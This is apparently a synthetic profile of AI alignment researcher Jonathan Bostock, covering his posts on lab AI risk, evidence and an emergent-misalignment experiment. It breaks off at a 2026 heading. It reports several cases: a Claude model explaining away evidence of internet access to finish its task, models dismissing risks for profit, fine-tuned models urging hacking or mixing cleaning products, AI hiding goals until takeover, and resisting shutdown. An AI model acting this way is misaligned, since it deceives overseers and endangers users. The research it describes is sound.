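# Jonathan Bostock on AI safety strategy, research priorities and governance

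## Who Jonathan Bostock is and what the posts assume

Jonathan Bostock is an AI alignment researcher who trained as a chemist. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Bostock has posted on the online forum LessWrong since at least 2022 as J Bostock (username Jemist), and writes about which AI systems people should worry about, how the field should judge evidence and choose experiments, and what governments should do. These views are spread across a few full posts, many short notes and comments, and a personal website.

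Bostock's website lists an MSci in artificial metalloenzymes from Cambridge and then a PhD in nanotechnology from Imperial College London. Metalloenzymes are proteins that use a metal to speed up chemical reactions. According to the Ward group's *Endowing Organometallic Chemistry with a (Genetic) Memory*, chemists make artificial ones by putting a non-biological helper molecule inside a protein scaffold. Bostock worked with Paul Barker's group at Cambridge. In *Unlocking the Full Evolutionary Potential of Artificial Metalloenzymes Through Direct Metal-Protein Coordination* (2020), Biggs, Klein and colleagues from that group argued for binding the metal directly to the protein, with the aim of improving such catalysts through laboratory evolution, in which researchers repeatedly mutate the protein, test the variants and keep the best.

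Bostock also came 14th at the 2018 International Chemistry Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A four-year MSci begun that autumn would have ended in 2022, so Bostock probably wrote that year's posts as a chemistry student with a side interest in AI, and probably wrote the 2024 post on AI in laboratory research during the doctorate. Bostock now works on the alignment team at Arcadia Impact and has volunteered since 2023 for PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI.

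### LessWrong and its formats

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of a long series of essays on how to reason well. He also had what the site's new user's guide calls an "ulterior motive": he hoped that people who reasoned better would also think better about AI. According to its welcome page, the team running the site mostly wants to make powerful AI turn out well. So Bostock writes for readers who already take the danger from AI seriously, and can skip arguments that an outsider would want to hear first.

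A full post has a title and its own page, and moderators sort it. According to LessWrong's FAQ, the front page is for posts that are of broad interest, will stay relevant, and try to explain rather than persuade. Everything else stays a "personal blogpost", including good writing about politics or current events. A post that calls for a campaign may therefore miss the front page regardless of its quality.

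A shortform, or quick takes, is a page where one user collects brief notes. LessWrong's *Shortform Beta Launch* defines shortform as writing that is short or took little time, explicitly including off-the-cuff thoughts and brainstorming. Comments are replies to other users.

These formats are not equally strong evidence of what Bostock thinks. In a full post, Bostock picked the question, chose the terms and had time to reconsider, so it is fair to treat the main claim as a considered view on that date. A shortform note is good evidence that Bostock found an idea worth airing, but weaker evidence that Bostock would defend it a year later. Comments need the most care because the other person's question shapes the answer. In one exchange from 2026, Bostock asks whether a government should jail an oil executive if climate change turned out far deadlier than experts forecast. Bostock is testing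 the other person's principles there, not proposing a policy. In another comment, Bostock writes that OpenAI's leadership works hard to put down politicians who suggest slowing AI, but concedes in a footnote to having no specific direct source and relying on what people on LessWrong understand to be true. That comment shows Bostock's impression of the company but doesn't prove the claim.

The site's guide for newcomers encourages people to admit mistakes by saying "oops", so a reversal between two comments may be what its users want to see. An upvote means that a reader wants to see more of something, so some readers who upvoted a popular post may have thought it wrong. Votes from users with a high standing count for more, and comments have a separate vote for agreement.

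### The terms the posts take for granted

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. It differs from incompetence, such as getting a sum wrong, but the border can be unclear, and Bostock has argued about where it lies. In 2026, the instructions given to Anthropic's Claude model wrongly stated that it had no internet access. Bostock rejects the reading that the model made an honest mistake by believing them, because it had strong evidence that it was on the real internet, seemed to explain that evidence away, and carried on with its task. In Bostock's view, the model's drive to succeed at the task shaped what it was willing to believe, which is misalignment even though a human error created the situation.

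Outer misalignment is when a system does what it was told, but the stated goal was a poor version of what people wanted. For example, people say they want legroom and fewer delays, but *The natural state is Goodhart* points out that booking websites list flights in order of price. The website sorts the flights correctly, but by the wrong measure. Chemists who breed enzymes describe the same problem with the saying "you get what you screen for."

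*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) describes something close to this in eight AI models, which had to judge whether to escalate a risk, with or without an instruction to pursue profit. The models acknowledged the risk more than 99% of the time either way. Without the instruction, 56.0% of their written reasoning cited profitability as a ground for raising the alarm, for instance because a lawsuit would cost more than an investigation. With the plainest version of the instruction, that share fell to 46.1%, while reasoning that used profit to dismiss the concern rose from 24.2% to 36.1%. The share of runs in which a model acknowledged the risk, dismissed it on financial grounds and didn't escalate it rose from 6.4% to 11.9%. With a version that called for balance, the figure was barely lower, at 11.2%. The models were following their instructions when their judgement shifted, but the shift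 was limited, and about seven runs in eight still didn't show the full pattern under either version.

Inner misalignment occurs when training leaves a system with a goal that differs from the one the training aimed at, which can happen even when the intended goal is a good one. Suppose a teacher praises pupils only for real understanding and is good at recognising it. One pupil comes to care about understanding and another about praise. Both give the same answers under that teacher, who can't tell them apart with any exam. If a new teacher then praises confident nonsense, the second pupil starts producing it. Similarly, developers who test an AI system only in conditions like those of its training learn little about which goal it has picked up.

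Much of Bostock's worry concerns agentic systems, which can plan and act towards a goal over many steps rather than only answer a query. Bostock also uses them. In 2026 Bostock set eight agents, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, to work on open problems in the mathematical theory of agents, and had two stronger models discuss and grade the output. Bostock expected "mostly slop" and later reported that almost all of it was, though one result, on whether two idealised forecasters can predict each other's prices, might be non-trivial. The agents kept losing track of what would make an answer valuable and returned things that only looked similar. Bostock also wanted to study the agents' reasoning, and hoped to catch some of them seeking reward in undesirable ways.

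Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company might fine-tune a general model on customer-service conversations to make it polite and brief. Researchers also use fine-tuning in experiments, as Bostock does in his current work, by training a model in one specific behaviour and then looking for changes in others.

The largest background claim is that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The mathematician Norbert Wiener stated the core argument long before modern AI, in a passage quoted in *What are you optimizing for?*, an article from the programmers' association ACCU. Wiener warned that if people start a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that they cannot step in before it finishes, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire,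 "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The article also describes a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to collect paperclips turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

Later versions of the argument add a reason why the machine would resist correction. Whatever its goal, it is more likely to reach it if it keeps running and controls more resources, so a capable enough system has a reason to avoid being switched off. Sceptics doubt that trained systems have goals stable enough to pursue so relentlessly, and they expect engineers to catch and fix faults in weaker systems, as they do with other machines. The second objection seems more important. If people can always intervene, they can repair a wrong purpose, so the argument for existential risk depends on there being, at some point, a system they can't correct.

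### Making AI safe, or stopping it

People who accept the risk disagree about what to do. Some work on technical methods for finding out what goals a system has, giving it better ones, or containing it if that fails. They argue that companies and states will build advanced AI whatever anyone says, and that a working safety method could spread without a treaty. They also need advanced systems to experiment on. Their critics reply that no known method would reliably work on a system much more capable than its makers, and that partial successes may give companies an excuse to go faster.

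Others want a pause, meaning a halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems. Its main attraction is that nobody needs to have solved alignment first. But rival governments would have to agree to it and verify that the others comply. If only the more careful developers stopped, the less careful ones could take the lead. Which route looks better depends a lot on whether one thinks the science or the politics is harder, and there is little evidence to settle that.

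It is quite possible to do both, and the usual reason is time. In a comment on AI control, the branch of safety research that tries to get useful work out of AI systems that might be misaligned while stopping them from doing harm, Bostock calls such work good, to a first approximation, "if we die six months to a year later than we otherwise would". Researchers could use those months to gather more evidence of misalignment and get AI shut down. They could also use AI to solve alignment, or learn something important by experimenting on the systems of the day. The first of these is a pause campaigner's hope and the other two are a technical researcher's, and the same delay serves them all. (It is also a fair sample of how much Bostock's comments assume. The sentence takes the death of everyone as the default and asks only about the date.)

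Bostock raises a weakness in the argument in the same comment. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, had suggested that control work might do net harm by making people less likely to learn how these systems misbehave. Good monitoring may prevent the incidents that would have alarmed people. Bostock infers that Shlegeris must think the other two uses of the time are weaker, but admits that this would be "putting words in his mouth".

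### The theoretical notes of 2022 and 2024

Bostock's earliest writing on AI is more about technical questions than campaigns or treaties. A note from 2022 considers making an AI's knowledge pass through a model of human concepts, because an AI may know a great deal in a form that nobody can read. People could in principle inspect that model, or use its concepts to state the AI's goals. This could go wrong in two fairly obvious ways. Some truths may not fit any human concept, so the AI would become less capable if its knowledge had to pass through the model. Or the AI might stay capable by using human concepts as a code for something else, and people who read them would misunderstand what it knew.

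Bostock also wrote posts in 2022 on how to define optimization, roughly the process by which something steers the world towards a particular result. According to *Defining optimization*, a page from a research group in the same area, powerful AI is dangerous because it can strongly optimize its surroundings, but the field has no accepted formal definition of a system that does so. Without one, researchers cannot say definitively whether a given system is an optimizer. An earlier attempt at a definition, *The ground of optimization*, looks for what a computer program solving a problem has in common with a team of people building a house. It treats the optimizer and the thing it works on as one physical system, which tends towards a small set of end states from many starting points, even when disturbed along the way.

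In October 2024 Bostock conjectured that a system that learns by imitating goal-seekers can easily blend their goals but cannot easily reverse them. If it has learned from some agents that pursue X and others that pursue Y, the conjecture implies that it could readily come to pursue a mixture such as 0.3X + 0.7Y, but would struggle to pursue −X, which means as little X as possible.

Chess makes the idea plausible. A strong player relies on judging positions and on a large stock of habits that bring good moves to mind. Anyone can reverse the judgement by preferring the positions that used to look bad, but a habit of noticing the few strong moves doesn't turn into a habit of noticing the few moves that would force a determined opponent to win. A player who wanted to lose would have to relearn much of the game. Training could still teach a reversed goal from scratch, since the conjecture is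 only that reversal doesn't come easily from imitation.

If it is right, a model that learned from human writing is unlikely to end up by accident with goals exactly opposite to people's. That is somewhat reassuring about malicious AI, but it offers little reassurance about misaligned AI in general, because a system can do damage without reversing any human value, for example by giving profit nearly all the weight and safety nearly none.

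## Which AI systems to worry about: the argument from laboratory research, 2024

Bostock's fullest account of which AI systems are dangerous concerns laboratories, which Bostock knew first-hand. *Risk Overview of AI in Bio Research* (2024) takes three systems that scientists built for research and judges each against three threats. Bostock must have written it after Google announced AlphaFold 3 in early May of that year, because it treats AlphaFold 4 as the next version.

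The post is short and full of jokes. Bostock was writing for people with very different estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone, and calls the result a "scattergun approach". The three threats concern why an AI would kill everyone, not how. Bostock assumes that a powerful enough AI would find a way, especially one with a biology laboratory attached, and asks why anyone is trying this.

### Three ways for an AI to go wrong

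Bostock gives an argument associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky for inner misalignment, where training leaves a system with the wrong goal. To be useful for reaching goals, a powerful AI must be able to plan, reflect on itself and act coherently, so it will behave as though it were maximising a single measure of value. Far more possible measures are bad for people than good. An AI that picked up a bad one would hide this until it could take over.

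Bostock admits to understanding this argument "poorly", and thinks it depends on whether the AI has an incentive to become self-reflective and coherent, and whether it can conceal its misalignment during training. The step about counting measures also needs some defence, because the fact that most possible goals are bad matters only if training picks among them more or less blindly. Bostock's own conjecture of October 2024, that imitators blend goals more easily than they reverse them, implies that some goals are much easier to reach than others.

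The example of outer misalignment, where the instruction itself is poor, is an AI told to cure cancer. It might kill people, since dead people don't get cancer. Less drastically, it might produce a pill that cures cancer but causes Alzheimer's, because nobody thought to rule that out. Bostock expects this risk to grow as people trust a system more and as its predictions become harder to understand.

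Creeping disempowerment is Bostock's name for people gradually losing control and bargaining power as AI outcompetes them at work and in decisions. Organisations that give more resources to AI do better than those that give more to people, and humanity's share of the future shrinks towards zero. This can happen even if no AI deceives anyone or misreads an instruction. It depends on whether people can stay involved in decisions without making those decisions worse. If they can't, a company that insists on human approval will lose to one that doesn't, so a careful company cannot solve the problem alone. Bostock suggests that people could agree to limit how much control they give to AI, or enhance human abilities to keep pace with it.

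### The nine verdicts

| System | Inner misalignment | Outer misalignment | Creeping disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Very low: nothing pushes it to become agentic or to model agents | None: it receives no goals that it could misinterpret | Little: it is valuable only to people doing research |
| AlphaFlow, which runs one chemical reactor | Fairly low for now: its reward model has no incentive to become agentic | Quite high: its reward is rigid and easy to exploit | Relatively low: people set the reward for each run |
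| GPT-4 instances running a laboratory | Depends on the company that trains the model | Relatively high, but perhaps lower than for AlphaFlow: the model has more context | Huge: large areas of research could run without people |

AlphaFold partly solves an old problem in biology, which is how to predict a protein's shape from its chain of building blocks. Researchers can easily determine the chain from a gene, but it folds into a complicated shape and may attach loosely to other proteins. Bostock compares researchers to aliens who have taken apart a million bicycles, studied the parts, and now want to know how a bicycle fits together. AlphaFold will save researchers a lot of time if it can replace cryo-electron microscopy, a very laborious way of finding the shape by experiment. It doesn't plan anything, and Bostock rates the overall risks from systems of this type as "very low".

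The verdict that AlphaFold poses no risk seems slightly too generous by Bostock's own test for outer misalignment. AlphaFold's predictions are hard to inspect, and a laboratory that gives up microscopy relies heavily on them. Bostock could fairly reply that a wrong protein shape is a mistake rather than a misread goal, but then the three threats leave out ordinary error, however serious.

AlphaFlow pursues a goal. In Bostock's example, researchers ask for gold particles 50 nanometres across with a silver shell 10 nanometres thick, and the system tries different conditions in its reactor until it succeeds. Its reward model learns from past experiments to predict how good the particles will be, and its search method explores possible sequences of steps, concentrating on the promising ones. Its great advantage is speed. In Bostock's experience, the most successful researchers are often those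 who wait least between an experiment and its follow-up, and AlphaFlow can start the next experiment almost immediately and run day and night.

AlphaFlow could score well on its measure of success while failing at its actual task. As a hypothetical example, if it judged particles only by the light they absorb, it might settle on a mixture of the wrong particles that absorbs the same light. Bostock rates this risk as quite high, which seems right as a judgement of likelihood. But a failure in a system that controls one reactor will mostly waste chemicals and time, whereas a general system that misreads an instruction could misuse all of the laboratory's capabilities. Bostock's ratings don't separate how likely a failure is from how severe it would be, so AlphaFlow's higher rating for outer misalignment doesn't make it more dangerous than a general system.

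The third system consists of many copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's general language model of the time. Some copies coordinate the others, some search the web, and some write code for robots that measure out and move liquids. GPT-4 wasn't very good at planning, so neither was the system. People still had to carry plates of samples from one machine to the next, which Bostock found one of the funniest examples of automation taking over intellectual work before manual work. Having people in that role does little to prevent disempowerment, because they make no decisions.

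On inner misalignment, Bostock points out that the scientists who build such a laboratory don't train the model inside it. They depend on AI companies to act responsibly, to which Bostock adds "(ha, ha ha)". The post gives no evidence for the sarcasm. It describes how a newer, more capable model could intercept a request the laboratory had sent to an older one and turn the equipment to harmful ends. The scientists would then gain little by choosing an older model they had tested well. But the scenario requires a misaligned model with access to its own company's traffic, and such a model would have many targets besides laboratories.

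Outer misalignment might be a smaller problem with a generally helpful language model than with AlphaFlow, because the model knows more about what people want. It can work out, for example, that a cancer patient doesn't want Alzheimer's. Bostock worries most about disempowerment. If AI chose the experiments, the goals and the drugs to market at a company such as AstraZeneca, its chief executive and board would no longer really be running it. Bostock calls this one of the riskiest approaches to AI-assisted research then under way, partly because the model is so easy to replace. Researchers who want a better AlphaFlow have to think about how to train it, whereas users of a language model can plug in a new one, and what they learned about the old one's safety may no longer apply.

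### What makes a system dangerous

Bostock's verdicts suggest a general rule, though he never states it. A system is more dangerous if it can plan and act, if it can do many kinds of task, and if it takes decisions away from people. Whether it works on proteins or nanoparticles matters much less. Someone who followed this rule would leave protein prediction largely alone and pay close attention to what a general model is allowed to decide in a laboratory, even if the laboratory studies something harmless.

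Three examples give the rule only limited support. All of them come from laboratory science, so they cannot show that a system's field is unimportant. Bostock would have needed to compare similar systems in different fields to show that. Generality raises the risk of disempowerment in Bostock's account but may lower the risk of outer misalignment. AlphaFlow is the most informative case because it acts by itself without being general. Bostock thinks it is likely to exploit its reward but unlikely to displace people, which suggests that agency alone is not enough for the worst outcome.

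Under the same rule, a safe tool can become dangerous when it is part of a larger system. Bostock warns that this could happen to any tool, including AlphaFold, and expects the highest risks to come from such combinations. A more general AlphaFlow might design better experiments if it modelled its own uncertainty, which would be a small step towards the self-reflection in Yudkowsky's argument. Bostock knew of no design that did this inherently, and expected that if one appeared, somebody would put it to a more dangerous use before chemists could use it.

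### People who misuse the tools

All three threats in the post originate with the AI. None involves a person deliberately using an obedient AI to do harm, which is what most biosecurity specialists worry about. A January 2024 paper from a US commission, NSCEB (2024), advises policymakers to consider the type of tool, the user's skill and the user's intent, but Bostock considers only the type of tool. Even Boiko and colleagues, the chemists behind a GPT-4 system of this kind, had published a security supplement with their work, calling for guardrails against using the system for harmful synthesis.

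This omission matters most for AlphaFold. Its lack of agency is a good reason to think that it won't turn against its users, but they could still use it to cause harm. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead argues that specialised tools of this broad class may pose greater risks than chatbots, which have had most of the attention, and probably need their own policy. According to a *biosecurity statements repository* last updated in July 2025, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, which developed AlphaFold 3, acknowledged that people could use the tool for harm, consulted experts and ran evaluations, and they require users to log in. So "very low" is a reasonable verdict on the risk of misalignment, but Bostock applies it to the risks in general, which the reasons in the post don't justify.

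Bostock comes close to discussing misuse once. In the post, Bostock says the riskiest directions for AlphaFold are methods that design a protein with properties the user asks for. Researchers who study misuse also worry about these methods. Bostock doesn't say whether the danger would come from a badly worded request or a malicious one.

It is still hard to say how large the danger from misuse is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, found that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk, but also that the existing studies were few, often speculative, and limited in their methods. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes a "distinct lack of empirical data" on specialised biological tools and says that most assessments had dealt with general chatbots. The finding of no immediate risk is only mildly reassuring,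 because it rests on so little evidence and AI models have improved a great deal since.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports the best experiment so far, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This counts against the idea that a chatbot of that period could turn anyone into a competent biologist, since laboratory work takes a lot of skill that is hard to learn from text. But the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and it didn't test the stronger models of late 2026.

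It also does not cover people who already have expertise. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the field has focused too much on whether AI helps novices. Moulange thinks AI has already crossed alarming thresholds in biology, and that too little money goes into defences.

In a note from December 2024, Bostock, a trained scientist, reported that Claude Sonnet 3.6 (the popular name for an Anthropic model released that October) had helped with some obscure biotechnology work. It had also made an error of seven to eight orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million to a hundred million. A chemist would probably notice a mistake of that size and could still use the rest of the answer, but a beginner might miss it and waste weeks. One person's experience proves little, but it offers a plausible reason why a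 trial on novices could understate how much experts gain. The same error would be more worrying in a laboratory where language models check each other's work, although a failed experiment would often expose it there too.

### Laboratories and combined systems by 2026

AI now plans experiments far less clumsily than the GPT-4 laboratory did. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds robot-run laboratories, connected an AI model to one of them. Technicians still work among Ginkgo's machines, but the model designed real biology experiments and used the results to design the next ones, faster than the researchers had seen before. Bostock admired the same short wait between experiments in AlphaFlow, but here a general model designs the experiments.

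Agents have taken over more of the work done away from the bench. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, researchers can give an agent broad directions and leave it to write, run and correct the code that operates biological design tools. Physical laboratory work remains a significant constraint. People therefore still have a large part in research, for much the same reason that they carried plates in 2024: robots can't yet do all the manual work. This protects human jobs more than human control, and the protection will weaken as robots improve.

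These agents are also the kind of combined system that Bostock expected to be the most dangerous, in which a general model plans and uses specialised biological tools. Some of the experts whom NTI consulted had noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more careful, and interviews suggested that the models' safeguards often got in the way of legitimate research. This caution is some evidence against Bostock's joke about responsible AI companies, although the companies also have commercial reasons to build such systems. By July 2026, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), Anthropic had launched a product called Claude Science and said that it would develop its own drugs. This brings the AstraZeneca example closer, although it does not make Anthropic a drug company run by AI, since people there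 may still choose the goals.

The same newsletter reports that the US government had Anthropic's best model, Fable, switched off in June and allowed its release about three weeks later. Any laboratory that had come to depend on the model would have lost it without much warning. Bostock worried in 2024 that somebody might change the model inside a laboratory at a moment's notice, and sudden withdrawal is another form of the same weakness. The shutdown also shows that people could still turn off a leading system, which would become harder if much of medical research relied on it.

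Bostock promised another post on combined systems and an update to the Sonnet note after three months. Neither seems to have appeared. Bostock's website mentions neither, though it lists only a few pieces of work and omits most of the LessWrong posts. The 2024 verdicts are therefore Bostock's last detailed ranking of laboratory systems, and they do not cover the combinations that Bostock thought most dangerous.

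## How the field should judge evidence and choose experiments, 2025

Three pieces Bostock posted in 2025 deal with how people reach conclusions about AI. A note from April criticises a set of estimates about animal welfare. A post from October names an error that Bostock saw behind those estimates and some forecasts about AI. An experiment from August tests whether a puzzling result in alignment research was as special as it looked.

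### Bees, neurons and effective altruism

The effective altruism movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI risk. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, estimates how intensely various animals can feel good or bad compared with people, so that donors can weigh spending on hens against spending on humans. In the note of 7 April 2025, Bostock attacked these estimates with an argument about neuron counts and concluded that effective altruists' reasoning isn't good enough for AI risk.

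Rethink Priorities' estimates look odd when compared with neuron counts, as in the case of honeybees. (The figures here are standard ones, not Bostock's.) A person has about 86 billion neurons and a bee about a million, yet the central estimate of a bee's range of welfare is about 7% of a person's. If that range grows in proportion to neurons, the estimate is about 6,000 times too high. If it grows only with the square root of the neuron count, a bee's range should be about 0.3% of a person's, and the estimate is still about 20 times too high.

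But neuron counts are a doubtful measure too. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, and few people would conclude that it can suffer three times as much. Many neurons control movement or process sight, and may add nothing to how bad pain feels. In reply to Bostock, the LessWrong user niplav raised a threshold view, on which moral weight doesn't rise smoothly with the number of neurons. These objections weaken the case for counting neurons, but they do little to support the 7% figure.

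Bostock returned to the subject in October, in *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts*, this time objecting to Rethink Priorities' method and calling its numbers "essentially meaningless". Rethink Priorities picks a list of traits to look for in animals and a list of theories of consciousness, then calculates from both, although nobody knows whether either list is complete. Bostock would rather read observations of animal behaviour and "go off of vibes". That avoids false precision, but people's vibes favour animals with expressive faces. A donor with a fixed budget still has to compare bees with hens, and even with a bad estimate can at least see which assumptions produced it.

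This criticism does not transfer easily to AI risk. One organisation's estimates are weak evidence about a whole movement, many of whose members also find those estimates hard to believe. Nobody can check how much a bee suffers, whereas researchers can test many claims about AI systems and drop the ones that fail. The criticism is strongest for AI claims that are similarly hard to check, such as forecasts of human extinction, which give no feedback until it is too late to use it. To extend the criticism to AI risk, Bostock needed to show the same mistake in both fields, which the October post tries to do.

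### Exhaustive Free Association

Bostock calls it Exhaustive Free Association when someone rules out A, B, C and D, adds "I can't think of any more things it could be!", and treats the question as closed. Ruling out possibilities is fine, but it is a mistake to assume that the ones that came to mind were all, or nearly all, of them.

In one of Bostock's examples, from computer security, an ordinarily cautious engineer lists the possible attacks and blocks each one, but an attacker uses a method that wasn't on the list. Another example concerns the "miracle of the sun" at Fátima, Portugal, where a crowd in 1917 reported that the sun behaved strangely. Ethan Muse, who defends the miracle, rebuts a very long list of natural explanations. Bostock writes as if the blogger Scott Alexander had settled the matter by pointing to a visual effect that people sometimes get from looking at the sun. Alexander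 was less sure, as a commenter showed by quoting his remark that sceptics had "at best, mildly irritated" the believers.

The most important example here is that of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, who estimated the chance that AI kills everyone. In Bostock's account, they considered pandemics, nuclear war and chemical weapons, decided that none would kill everybody, and gave an estimate that Bostock recalls as below one percent. They missed possibilities such as an AI that takes over the whole supply chain and heats the atmosphere to 150°C as a by-product of its industry.

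A commenter who had taken part in the tournament remembered it differently, saying that most superforecasters never got as far as listing weapons because they couldn't see how AI would become powerful enough to make a list worth writing. If that is right, Bostock has misidentified the mistake. A longer list of ways to die wouldn't have changed these forecasters' minds, but evidence about how fast AI was improving might have. This is still a failure of imagination, as the participant suggested calling it, but it concerns the single premise that AI could become that powerful rather than an incomplete list.

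Another commenter accepted Bostock's account. The forecasters had considered known types of disaster, and the commenter argued that they should instead have listed the things people need to stay alive, such as farmland, clean water and a bearable temperature, and asked whether AI could take each one away. For instance, AI agents that earned enough money through trade might outbid people for land. This advice seems more useful than telling forecasters to think harder, because there are far fewer things people need than ways to take them away.

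Bostock's own 2024 list of three threats from laboratory AI has a similar gap, because it leaves out deliberate misuse. The October post doesn't mention this omission, though it would have made a good example, because Bostock knew the field firsthand and still missed this threat.

### When a list is good enough

Bostock calls most bad reasoning by clever people "almost good reasoning". He accepts reasoning by elimination in two situations. In the first, a mathematician proves that a problem reduces to exactly 523 cases and then checks them all; the hard part is the reduction. In the second, the question belongs to one obvious family of familiar cases. Someone who has been to plenty of parties can list what a party needs and will probably not forget much. Schools and universities set many problems that suit this method, which may be why people come to trust it too much.

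Several readers thought the post was too hard on everything in between. One asked what a person should do after an honest search turns up nothing, if not lower the probability. How far to lower it depends on how good the search was. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that some disaster is possible and fails to think of a route to it. If the forecaster would have spotted a real route 95% of the time, the chance should fall to about 1%. If the forecaster would have spotted it only half the time, the chance should fall to 11%. Two people can therefore run the same search, find nothing, and reasonably disagree by a factor of nine. A version of Bostock's point still holds, because the argument is about how good people are at thinking of routes, and a list of rejected routes is little evidence of that.

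Another reader pointed out that people constantly infer the best explanation from a short list, and are usually right to. Someone who finds their door unlocked probably forgot to lock it, even though they haven't considered countless other explanations.

A commenter gave the best answer to that, proposing that lists fail mainly when there is an opponent. An attacker who finds one route blocked will look for another, so the routes the defender thought of are least likely to matter. This applies to computer security and a hostile AI, but not to consciousness, because nobody is hiding the true theory and today's theories may well be close. On this view, Bostock is right about AI but wrong about Rethink Priorities, so the two cases lack the connection that the April note relied on.

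In a reply that is almost certainly Bostock's (it shares a very unusual word with one that is), the writer resists this and leans towards treating every argument as coming from a hostile environment unless there is strong evidence otherwise, because persuasive arguments spread whether or not they are true, so the ones that reach people have been selected for persuasiveness. This reasoning has some merit, but it applies just as well to persuasive arguments that AI will kill everyone. Bostock concedes in the post that "Exhaustive Free Association!" is a very general objection. Anyone can use it against any conclusion they dislike, and they should have to say roughly where the missing possibility might be.

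### The "any crap" experiment

Two months earlier, Bostock had tested a possibility that other researchers might not have listed. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user. According to the summary quoted by Willison (2025), the model then asserted that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice in reply to prompts unrelated to code. Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow data is called emergent misalignment. A referee noted in the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* version that it didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, so it was natural to think the model had picked up on the bad intent behind the code.

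Anders Woodruff then got the effect from training data that showed no bad intent. He fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture, and 15.9% of its answers to the original team's questions were misaligned. Training on popular tastes produced notably less misalignment. In a comment on that work, Bostock proposed training a model only on answers like "dog poo", and said anyone could take the idea if a week passed without a result.

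*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* followed on 27 August 2025. Bostock did the work in an afternoon, and Claude wrote almost all of the code. Claude also wrote the training data, 200 question-and-answer pairs with correct, harmless but scatological answers. For example, the assistant suggests manure when asked how a farmer might improve crop yields. A separate copy of Claude checked the answers and found nothing harmful. Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model than Woodruff's, on these pairs and named the result "J'ai pété" (French for "I farted").

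Bostock then asked the fine-tuned model and the unmodified one the original team's eight questions, 200 times each. The questions include "hey I feel bored" and a request for advice from someone who has had enough of their husband. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer for harmfulness and coherence, and Bostock dropped the incoherent ones. Harmful answers were rare, but the fine-tuned model gave them much more often than the unmodified one did. The worst went beyond lavatory jokes. One expressed a wish to hack into government systems, and another encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products, which can release chlorine.

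The post gives these results as a plot and not as a rate, so nobody can set them directly beside Woodruff's 15.9%. The judge also tended to give scores in steps of five, and most answers got exactly five, which made the first version of the plot nearly unreadable. Owain Evans asked what it meant, and warned that fine-tuning on harmless data can by itself produce 1–2% misalignment on these questions. ("Owain Evans critiques my plot" had not been among the outcomes Bostock expected.)

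Bostock added a control, a model trained on the same questions with normal answers from Claude. It gave fewer harmful answers than the model trained on scatological data, which addresses part of Evans's worry. But Bostock noticed that the two training runs weren't equally large. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training answers, fell from about 6 to 1 for the scatological model and from about 3 to 1 for the control. The scatological model had therefore changed two or three times as much, and some of the difference in harmful answers may come from how much it changed rather than from what it was trained on.

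Another user's test suggests that content matters as well. The user rewrote the answers in the language of mystical spirituality, so that a farmer spreading manure became consciousness fertilising itself. The starting loss was about 7, higher than Bostock's, but the model became less misaligned. This is good evidence that strange data isn't always enough, contrary to Bostock's conclusion that "pretty much anything" can trigger the effect. A co-author of the original paper made the same point by citing controls that hadn't produced the effect, such as secure code. Bostock did show that the data needn't be harmful, which is a smaller claim but still a surprising one.

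### Why the experiment had to be silly

The title borrows from a 2020 chemistry paper, *Will Any Crap We Put into Graphene Increase Its Electrocatalytic Effect?* Chemists had been adding one exotic element after another to graphene, a form of carbon, and reporting each time that it had become a better catalyst. The paper's authors added bird droppings and got the same result, because pure carbon is such a poor catalyst that almost any impurity improves it.

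A commenter under Bostock's post explains the joke's purpose. The commenter is almost certainly Bostock, because the comment describes the post's intended effect as its author would. The commenter argues that if many papers report an effect under many different conditions, the effect is probably easy to produce, but researchers can take a long time to stop being surprised by it. Once somebody has produced it with "literal poo", another demonstration is no longer interesting, and people can move on to explaining it. The commenter adds that a more thorough version, with several similar datasets and a sober title, would have been less effective because it would have drawn attention to yet more demonstrations.

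This is a sensible use of an afternoon, because even a rough experiment is worth running if it might make a dozen larger ones unnecessary. The analogy with graphene is incomplete, though, because chemists could explain why any impurity would help, while Bostock had no explanation and the commenters offered several conflicting ones. One thought the fine-tuning had made the model forget its safety training. Another thought nearly the opposite, that the model had seen so many normal chatbots that it took the strange answers as a sign it should imitate an evil one. The second commenter found it worrying that both explanations sounded so plausible.

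Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #132 Part 2* that if, as the second explanation holds, any output that clashes with the assistant's usual character can undo its alignment, then current methods depend heavily on keeping that character in place and are "extremely brittle".

### What researchers found in 2026

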